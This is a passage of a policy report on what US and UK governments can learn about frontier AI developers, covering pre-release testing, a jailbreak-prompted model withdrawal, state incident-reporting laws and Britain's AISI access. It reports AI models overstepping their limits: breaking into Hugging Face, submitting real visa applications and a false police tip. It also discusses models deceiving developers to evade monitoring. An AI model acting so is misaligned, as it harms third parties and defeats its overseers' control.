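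Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether. By then CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but CAISI has not said so publicly.

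Whether or not the order was justified, it shows a limit of access. Officials had helped test the safeguards before the launch, but within days they learned of a bypass from a private company. More testing would make such surprises rarer but would not rule them out, since Anthropic considers every safeguard in the industry vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks and thinks someone will probably find universal ones eventually.

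It is also unclear how much the earlier testing informed the decision. CAISI is part of the department that sent the letter, and its staff knew Fable's safeguards well, but Rasser could not establish whether anyone independently checked Amazon's claims before the government acted. If one part of a government does not use what another part knows, other states cannot count on being told it.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

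OpenAI was already discussing its next model with the administration when Anthropic had to withdraw Fable and Mythos. A source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said the White House had been able to preview GPT-5.6's abilities. On 24 June, Altman spoke to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release it only to approved partners at first. Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

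The GPT-5.6 preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI gave the government the companies' names. Altman told employees that officials were approving access one customer at a time, Quartz (2026) reported.

OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July. Altman said that the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and called the government's technical abilities impressive (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)). If that is accurate, officials understood the model well enough to get changes made before most people could use it. This is the best evidence so far that access before release can give the government knowledge it would otherwise lack. But neither side has published a list of the changes, so other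 states cannot tell which problems the officials found or whether OpenAI solved them.

### A framework that the government has not published

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework. On 3 August, a White House official told CBS News that it was complete and that the administration would discuss it with companies the next day. The White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). By September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right was calling for it to be published.

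The administration had still not released it in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what remained unclear, including which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to allies that test models themselves. Britain's AISI had no pre-release access to Claude Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. An ally without access must rely more on what Washington tells it, without knowing the rules under which Washington got its information.

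### Is this licensing in practice?

Many critics, on both sides of American politics, argue that the voluntary system is really a licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, concluded in June that the order had created a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, agreed. It argued that OpenAI must have noticed what happened to Anthropic, and that a programme is not really voluntary if the government punishes companies that do not go along with it.

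The administration's defenders can cite the order's explicit disclaimer. A source told Axios that the government had intervened over GPT-5.6 because the model was about as capable as Mythos, not because officials had suddenly become more forceful. OpenAI had also started working with the government before the action against Anthropic, so fear cannot explain all of its cooperation.

The law may also favor the companies. According to an analysis in Just Security, the administration could not lawfully create a permit system without authority from Congress, and courts would quickly block one. The letter to Anthropic relied on export-control law, but it is unsettled whether that law applies when a foreigner uses a model running on American servers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over this on 23 June.

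Judging by the events of June and July, the critics have the better case. The government made one company get a licence to serve foreign users, then approved another company's customers individually. A developer with a similarly capable model would have been rash to release it over the government's objection. Outsiders can't judge whether this is still true under the August framework.

But even if the government has the power of a licensing authority, it knows less than one would. Stamos compared the situation with aviation, where the regulator has written rules and keeps staff inside Boeing's factories. An aircraft maker must show the regulator how it designs and builds planes. An AI developer that wants to launch a model has a strong incentive to show officials that model, but no similar incentive to show them its other models, training plans or security failures.

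Pressure over releases can also lead companies to volunteer more information, or less. After the shutdown, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models, notify them quickly of serious jailbreaks and send them its reports on hackers before publication. But a company that saw two models taken off the market over a report of one narrow flaw might hesitate to report a flaw of its own. Which effect is stronger will depend partly on whether officials respond to the next report in a more measured way.

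### What an American official could tell another state

An American diplomat with full use of everything the government learned through these arrangements could truthfully say that five companies had agreed to testing before release, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. The diplomat could also say that the White House knew about GPT-5.6's abilities before the public did, and that the government had shown it could get a model off the market within hours.

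The diplomat could report how testers examined a particular model and what they found. For example, the diplomat might accurately say that CAISI tested a certain version in May, with its safeguards removed, to see how well it could help with biological weapons, and that it performed no better than earlier models. This would be useful to another state and more reliable than the developer's own assurance, but it would soon be out of date. Anthropic replaced an important part of Fable's safeguards within three weeks of launch, and companies also update the models themselves.

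The diplomat could truthfully say that the testers had not bypassed a model's safeguards, but not that nobody can. The diplomat also could not say that the government has examined every powerful American model, because some developers have no agreement and those that do can withhold internal models. In late June 2026, nothing OpenAI is publicly known to have shown officials would have supported an assurance that they had seen its most dangerous systems.

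Many of the declarations that states might want from each other would cover every developer in a country. A declaration that no company is training a model above an agreed size, for instance, requires knowing about every large training run in the country. CAISI and the NSA usually get access to a model when its developer is preparing to release it, after most of the training is over. To make such a declaration, an American official would need information that companies have to report whether or not they plan to release the model.

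## What must developers report to American authorities?

For about a year, developers had to tell the federal government about their largest training runs, whether or not they planned to release the models. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, imposed this duty. Congress has not replaced it. The clearest legal duties on American developers now come from state laws, and the reports go to state offices.

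### The federal duty that lapsed

Biden's order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industries important to national defence, including the power to make companies answer questions. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the order stopped well short of taking over the companies, but made it normal for the state to demand information about their models and computing clusters.

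The order applied to companies that were training, or planned to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was $10^{23}$. These companies had to tell the government about current and planned training and how they protected it from intruders. They also had to report who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and how the model had performed when testers tried to make it do harm.

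Anyone who acquired a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines sat in one data centre, had links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform $10^{20}$ operations per second. Running at full speed, a cluster of exactly that size would take $10^{26} / 10^{20} = 10^{6}$ seconds, or about 12 days, to complete a training run of $10^{26}$ operations, the threshold at which runs had to be reported. Real clusters run well below their theoretical speed, so a month is more realistic. A government with a full list of such clusters would have known most of the places where a company could do a run of that size in a reasonable time.

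In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, proposed a rule to make this reporting routine. Every quarter, a company would tell the bureau if it had crossed either threshold or planned to do so within six months. The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The proposal would raise the network-speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second. The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

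The rule never took effect. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, which ended the government's claim to advance notice of large training runs, the companies' own test results, details of how they guarded their weights, and the location and size of their clusters. It is unclear how much of this information the government had received by then. The Biden White House announced in January 2024 that it had used the act to compel reports from developers, but it did not publish how many it received or what they contained.

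The duty also ended just as it was starting to matter. By outside estimates, few if any models had crossed the $10^{26}$ threshold when Biden signed the order, and xAI's Grok 3, released the month after Trump revoked it, was among the first to do so.

If companies had reported fully under the order, an official could have told another state how many training runs above $10^{26}$ operations they were planning, or that they were planning none. The Defense Production Act generally bars publication of companies' confidential answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence. But a government can give a total without naming the companies.

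### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, uses the same threshold as Biden's order. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ operations, and a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report "critical safety incidents" to the state and publish a short report when it releases a new model. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

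New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kwon and Casper describe its provisions on internal use as nearly identical to California's. But New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there, and to renew it every two years. California has no such register, so it has to work out for itself which companies its law covers. New York's law applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state.

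| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines that one occurred |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule | Every three months |
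| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

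The fines are small for these companies. A million dollars is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue at which a developer counts as "large", and the leading developers earn many times that threshold. Bad publicity and scrutiny from a state attorney general are probably stronger reasons to comply.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The term covers cases where someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without authorisation and this leads to death or injury. It also covers cases where a developer loses control of a model and someone is killed or injured as a result, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

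The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but it does not have to hurt anyone.

Most of the break-ins of 2026 would be hard to fit into this definition. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. The same is true of the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google. The strongest argument for a mandatory report concerns the message board that OpenAI's models improvised, but the state would still have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI to evade its controls and that this increased the risk of catastrophe. A developer could conclude in good faith that the law didn't require it to report anything.

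The deadlines also start only once the developer identifies an incident. California allows 15 days from when the developer discovers it, and New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that one took place. Even if Anthropic's January break-in had been serious enough to qualify, the company could have met either deadline by reporting it in August, when it found the records.

### Summaries of the risks inside companies

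The confidential summaries are the closest thing in American law to a regular report on internal deployment. Companies send them to a state office even if nothing has gone wrong and the model is never released. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper questioned how much a regulator could learn from these summaries, and the text of the law mostly supports their doubts.

California and New York require large developers to explain in their frameworks how they review their risk assessments before they release a model or "use it extensively internally". Critics have objected that neither state defines "extensively". A company could have thousands of employees working with a model and still call this testing. But California's SB 53 requires a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, whether or not that use is extensive. The undefined term may delay a company's own review, but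 the company must still report any assessment it has already made.

Timing is a bigger problem than Kwon and Casper suggested. They treated the summaries as quarterly, but three months is only the default under SB 53, and a developer can choose "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the state in writing. Even three months can be too long for a model the company keeps changing. In their example, a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be able to do far more. If the company judges each change too minor to matter under its own criteria, it need not disclose anything before the next summary.

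Their most serious objection is that the state receives a summary without the test results, methods or records behind it, and neither law provides a way to check it. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek a fine for them, which should discourage lying. But the ban does not cover statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, and many of the errors developers made in 2026 were of that kind. For example, OpenAI prematurely reported a complete shutdown after the Hugging Face break-in, and a state office with only a summary could not have caught that mistake.

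Illinois's audits could fill part of this gap from 2028, since an auditor who can read a company's internal records can compare them with its claims. The audits will help more if auditors can examine the models themselves as well as the company's written procedures.

The state laws do not replace the reporting that Washington lost when Biden's order lapsed. A developer does not have to tell California or New York that it is about to start a training run, or disclose the location and size of its clusters. A summary sent to California in June 2026 might have mentioned the unreleased OpenAI model that later broke into Hugging Face, but the law requires an account of risks, which a company can give without listing its models.

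### The visa applications

The federal government began to demand incident reports in October 2026, after an AI model applied for American visas. Anthropic had been testing how the model filled in a practice copy of a government form. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It sent one application in May and 19 in August, all incomplete.

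Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. A department official said that it had not processed any of the applications and that nobody had hacked its systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The first application had reached the department in May, but there is no sign that anyone there knew an AI model had sent it until Anthropic told them.

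In July, another Anthropic model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Hoefer writes that Anthropic discovered the tip in late September and told the police in early October, and that the police complained about the roughly two-month delay. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a stricter reporting deadline would have saved only days.

Neither episode appears to meet California's definition of a critical safety incident. If New York's law had been in force and covered the visa applications, its 72-hour reporting deadline would have passed well before Anthropic contacted the State Department.

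### The task force and its demand

The response came from the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump had announced on 4 October. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its wider membership includes the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026).

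On 9 October, the task force told all AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to repair any harm. It said this "notification and remediation process is not optional" and called it "a critical national security obligation". The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described this as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

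The statement referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers rather than to a law. The memorandum is apparently the accord that their chief executives signed at the White House in September. ABC News called that accord voluntary, and Trump has called it "morally binding" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force has no statutory authority either (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). A president can direct federal agencies, but cannot create a new legal duty for private companies without a basis in statute or the Constitution. A company that ignored the statement would risk the administration's anger, which Anthropic had already experienced in June, but it would not clearly be breaking any law.

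Curi and colleagues noted that the statement left enforcement and penalties unclear. Companies had to report "incidents involving their models," which could mean anything from a stolen model to a customer using a chatbot to write a fraudulent email. The statement named no office to receive the reports and did not specify whether companies had to report "immediately" after an incident happened or after they understood it.

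The administration has begun to fill in some of these details. At the task force's first formal meeting, on 15 October, it assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites. It has until about mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology.

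### Voluntary guidance with a broader definition

A day after that meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published guidance on handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. (CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, protects civilian networks.) *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten practices, the ninth of which is to notify the government. All ten are voluntary, although the task force had said a week earlier that notification was not optional.

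The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent, without instruction from anyone, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set on its task or the operator's means of overseeing it. Actions that a hacker tricks the agent into taking do not count, because someone instructed them. As Hoefer explains, an event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also covers near-misses and encourages companies to share information about incidents and near-misses with the three bodies. Companies should also reconstruct what their agents did and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter.

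Anthropic's visa applications and several of the summer's break-ins fit this federal definition well. The definition therefore covers the events that other governments would most want to hear about, but companies don't have to report them. California's law makes reporting mandatory but covers very few of these events.

### Threats and incentives

Developers have good reason to be careful about what they put in an incident report. Hoefer observes that a candid account of what failed, and when engineers knew, would help prevent the next incident but would also help anyone suing or prosecuting the company.

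In November the task force seems to have changed its approach. It advised federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for at least 12 months to encourage companies to report serious incidents voluntarily, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Emergent is a software company, and its article is weak evidence of what happened in a closed meeting. If the account is right, it suggests officials doubted that the October demand would produce enough reports. The advice would not protect companies from private lawsuits or state attorneys general, so companies that report incidents would still face some legal risk.

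The Department of Justice (2026) took a firmer tone on 3 December, when it announced guidance that prosecutors will use to judge compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI. According to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), the memo cites the September accord and calls for internal controls that detect problems quickly. This gives the accord some indirect legal weight, because a company under investigation for another reason may have to explain why it did not follow the accord. However, the department said it would not be a "general regulator" of AI or create a new legal regime.

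Existing law may not apply to many of these incidents. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but that experts doubt American law covers harm by agents that act without instructions. The main federal hacking law, for example, punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation, and it would be hard to show that anyone at Anthropic intended its model to do so.

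Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly lie to a federal agency about something important. Developers therefore have a strong reason to be truthful when they report an incident, but they may face no penalty for not reporting it.

### State reports and foreign policy

The Constitution forbids US states to make treaties, and they need the consent of Congress for binding agreements with foreign powers. Only the federal government can therefore give Britain or China a formal assurance about an American developer. But the offices with a legal right to regular reports from developers belong to the state governments of California and, from January, New York.

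SB 53 allows, but does not require, California's attorney general or its emergency office to pass incident reports on to the federal government. Before doing so, they must consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. New York's office may also share reports with other government entities, as Kwon and Casper note. Neither law sets a deadline for sharing them. It is unclear whether California has ever forwarded a report.

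The summaries of internal risk are even less likely to be passed on. California's provision on forwarding mentions incident reports and employees' disclosures, but not these summaries. Another provision requires the emergency office to limit access to them to staff with a specific need to know. This restriction makes sense for sensitive information, but it means that the best regular source on internal deployment may stay in a state office that mainly responds to earthquakes and wildfires.

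Federal investigators could probably subpoena a particular state report, but they would first need some reason to think it existed. Kwon and Casper found a similar circular problem in regulators' dealings with companies.

Politics may also discourage states from sharing information with the federal government. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court. State officials can still cooperate, and would have every reason to in an emergency, but in ordinary times a state office has less reason to volunteer what it knows to a department that may be trying to abolish its powers.

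Some reports can reach the federal government faster. Under California's law, a developer must alert an appropriate authority when lives are in imminent danger, and that authority could be a federal one such as the FBI. A developer can also contact federal officials directly, as Anthropic did over the visa applications.

California's law also offers a more systematic solution. The emergency office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's own incident reporting rules if its standards are at least as strict. A developer could then choose to follow the federal standard, and would violate California law if it failed to meet it. In principle, this could make voluntary federal guidance binding on companies that chose it, and their reports would go directly to the federal government. But the guidance would need to match California's deadlines and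 other requirements, and California might have to give up receiving the reports itself.

Starting in 2027, California must publish anonymised reports each year, which anyone can read, including foreign governments. The reports will combine incidents from different companies and leave out anything that would endanger trade secrets or national security. Another country could learn from them roughly how many critical safety incidents developers had reported, but not which company was involved in any of them. SB 53 does not list foreign governments among those to whom California may forward the individual incident reports, so a country that wanted the details would have to ask Washington, which may not have them, or the developer itself.

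## What can Britain learn about developers that are mostly American?

Britain gets most of its knowledge of American developers from the developers themselves. Since 2023 its AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested their models by agreement, often before release, and Britain has probably learned more this way than any other foreign government. But no British law requires companies to let AISI test their models, and in September 2026 it emerged that Britain needed Washington's tolerance as well as the companies' consent.

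### What AISI receives

In August 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that AISI had pre-deployment access to almost every frontier model from a Western company, and that only the United States had the same access.

AISI has the money and staff to make use of this access. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put its workforce at roughly 100 in May, recruited from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and its government funding at £360 million. Although that money covers several years, it far exceeds the $10 million or so that CAISI was due to get in 2026. AISI pays staff below the senior leadership at most £145,000 a year, and many of its staff turned down pay packages worth millions at AI companies.

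AISI's testers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have examined. They needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. In April, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. One of its tests is a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the test, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials could give those figures to another state on their own authority, without relying on the word of Anthropic or the US government.

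AISI knows much less about how the companies work. The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers receive no information about how developers train the leading models, and that AISI has no regulatory power. This matters most for the companies' use of AI in their own research. In November, AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that companies were now using AI to build their next models, that there was evidence this was speeding up development, and that how far it would go was "highly uncertain". Burnham read the passage aloud to MPs on 30 November (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). AISI has no right to see the developers' records of how much of this work AI does today.

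Burnham also told the MPs that his warning drew on direct conversations with the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry had become worried themselves. A prime minister can learn things in such conversations that no test would reveal, but the companies choose what to mention.

Other states would have trouble finding out which models AISI has missed. A parliamentary question in January 2026 noted that Google had given AISI Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on the models it can access, because of commercial and security sensitivities.

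### Joint tests and the Gemini dispute

AISI's relations with Washington used to be closer. In April 2024 the British and American governments signed a memorandum on testing AI models together. That autumn AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before their release. They examined what each model could do in biology, hacking and software development. They also tried to get round Claude's safeguards, and the American team mostly succeeded with techniques that were already public.

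The joint tests give a third state better evidence than one government's assurance would, because two teams with their own methods examined the same model and each could have spotted the other's mistakes. Britain's knowledge was also as recent as the US government's, at least for the two models tested.

But access was patchy even then. At the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the companies agreed to testing before release. A few months later, according to Computer Weekly, a House of Commons committee was already worried by reports that AISI could not get some developers' models in time.

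Many of Google DeepMind's researchers still work in London, although Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, a Californian research group, in 2023. British law could reach those researchers and their records, which could make Google DeepMind easier for Britain to learn about than other developers. Parliament has not yet used this advantage to give AISI access by statute, so Google DeepMind cooperates voluntarily, as the American companies do.

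This led to a dispute in 2025. At a summit in Seoul the year before, Google had signed safety commitments in which companies promised to explain how they assess severe risks. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, calling the release experimental, but didn't publish a safety document until weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promises, in a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. Google replied that it was honouring them and that AISI was among the outside bodies that had tested the model. Its critics said AISI had received the model only after the public did.

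Both sides could be right. The Seoul commitments asked companies to explain how governments are involved in assessing risks, "if at all", so a company could keep its word without giving AISI a model before release. The dispute also dragged on even though it was about dates, which AISI could have given in a sentence. A testing body that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason not to contradict that company in public.

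### The models AISI did not get

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only on 1 September 2026, alongside a more widely available model, Claude Fable 5.1. About nine days later, the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before the launch, although comparable American organisations had. eWeek notes that the report's sources were people familiar with the matter.

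The Next Web repeats the newspaper's statement that this was the first time a company had withheld a major model from AISI before launch. That is hard to reconcile with the complaints of 2024 and 2025. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says only that this was the first time Anthropic had done so.

The British government reacted mildly in public. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and that the week before it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of release. The government had refused in January to name the models it was given, but it was evidently willing to name one when that helped show that cooperation was going well. Privately, officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist, according to the Financial Times.

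On 24 September, two days after Anthropic and OpenAI launched further models, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cybersecurity policy. A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. The official added that the companies were American and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

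The stated reason is plausible. A model that finds flaws in software could find them in American government networks, and American officials would want to fix those flaws before anyone abroad, even an ally, had the model. The request would also only delay British testing, not prevent it. But the length of the delay would depend on how quickly American testers worked, and CAISI has less than a third of AISI's staff. If the American review finished after the launch, AISI would have no chance to get problems fixed beforehand.

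AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra in early September shows that any standing policy of the kind the official described allowed British tests before release. The official's claim could still be true, since American testers may have gone first.

Very little of this is on the record. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) describes Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. An unnamed British official then confirmed the story to Bloomberg. The companies declined to comment. The firmest facts are about access to Mythos 5.1. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that AISI lacked access, and Anthropic had announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model. Anthropic also wrote that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to foreign partners.

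That last statement suggests that Washington had some part in the decision on Mythos 5.1, but it does not prove that Anthropic was obeying the White House's request. Nobody has disclosed the date of the request. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) presents it as an order that caused Anthropic to withhold the model, which goes further than the September reports.

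There is even less evidence for the reversal. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped its objection after lobbying by Narayan. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), Reuters' account in the Straits Times, attributes the news entirely to the Telegraph and notes that neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies had responded to questions. It is unclear whether American testers must still go first, or whether AISI received Mythos 5.1 after the reversal.

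Butcher's summary lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose models AISI could test again, but the September reports mention only OpenAI and Anthropic, so the summary may be imprecise. If Google was also subject to the request, Britain would have needed Washington's permission to test models built partly in London.

### How much Britain stood to lose

AISI can test a publicly released model as any other customer can. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna launched on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*), and AISI could have started testing the public versions immediately. It would not have had the versions without safeguards that developers give to government testers.

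AISI did not have this alternative with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered the model only to American organisations. Companies restrict models they consider dangerous, and Washington has most reason to object to sharing those same models, so British access is least secure for the dangerous models Britain most needs access to.

Several people had warned of this in July, after American export controls cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models. The House of Commons science committee wrote that Britain might be unable to count "even on its allies" for access (quoted in Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thought it unclear whether Britain would have access to the most advanced AI, and on what terms. These warnings were mainly about using AI for science and economic growth, but in September the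 same weakness affected Britain's ability to find out what the models could do.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent". Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects more such withholding. The Next Web quotes McBride as calling any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", because, McBride argues, Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The Telegraph's report of a reversal within about two and a half weeks of Politico's story counts somewhat against McBride's prediction. Britain had something to offer, because AISI is larger than CAISI and had alerted Anthropic to Mythos 5's unauthorised actions in August.

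One of the AI Security Institute's stated tasks is to inform allied governments about AI's capabilities and risks. Some of those governments have no access to unreleased models themselves, so they also lose information about a model when the institute does.

### Would a statute help?

The voluntary system has worked quickly. AISI had results on the first Mythos model within a week of its announcement, whereas the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only on 10 September, three months after its launch, following long talks. A company may also be franker with testers who cannot fine it. Anthropic handed over an unprotected model with notes on its known weaknesses, which takes some trust, and a company's lawyers might advise against giving a regulator more than the law requires. Technical staff can also change a test within days as models improve, while a test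 written into law would soon be out of date.

Narayan relied on arguments like these when he told Reuters that he cared about outcomes and would not be "obsessing only with the mechanism". He would consider regulation if voluntary access no longer protected the public.

Critics reply that the system works only while everyone wants it to. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued after the Mythos 5.1 report that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth". *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concludes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee, whose MPs come from three parties, identifies ten gaps in British law. Four directly affect what the government can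 know: it has no statutory power of access to models, there is no independent check on companies' safety claims, companies do not have to report incidents, and whistleblowers have too little protection.

On 4 September the chair of the science committee, Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan which reporting requirements covered incidents like OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). Three days later Narayan told Parliament that existing good security practice, with comprehensive monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented the summer's incidents (*Artificial intelligence update* (2026)). Narayan promised £115 million for two programmes, one on biosecurity and one to build a government team that responds to incidents involving AI agents. Narayan announced no duty on developers to report such incidents, so the new team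 may have to wait for a company or a victim to contact it.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members sit in both houses of Parliament, made the broadest demand on 14 September. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), it called for a new AI bill and a single regulator with what its chair, Alex Sobel, called "the teeth to ensure enforcement". The committee was mostly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress, but a regulator that could investigate those harms would need powers to demand information, which might also apply to frontier developers.

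The government had two months to reply. In a letter to another committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The deadline passed on 14 November, and three days later a group of campaigners and academics complained in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) that no response had appeared. By December the government was saying that international agreement should come first. It plans to seek common safeguards through its G20 presidency in 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), and has proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the purpose.

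In an earlier reply to the science committee, the government agreed that Britain needed AI legislation and said it would put AISI on a statutory footing (SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*). Researchers and lawmakers called for a statutory footing again in September 2026 (Figueiredo 2026, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*). The government had said the change was meant to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers. A law with that aim would make AISI harder to abolish, but companies could still refuse to work with it.

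A smaller change may come sooner. Butcher, citing the Telegraph, reports that Narayan planned to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to tighten critical infrastructure operators' duties to report AI-related breaches. Britain would then learn about some incidents from victims. A hospital or power company could report a network breach, but it might not know which model was responsible, and it would not know about incidents that stayed inside a developer.

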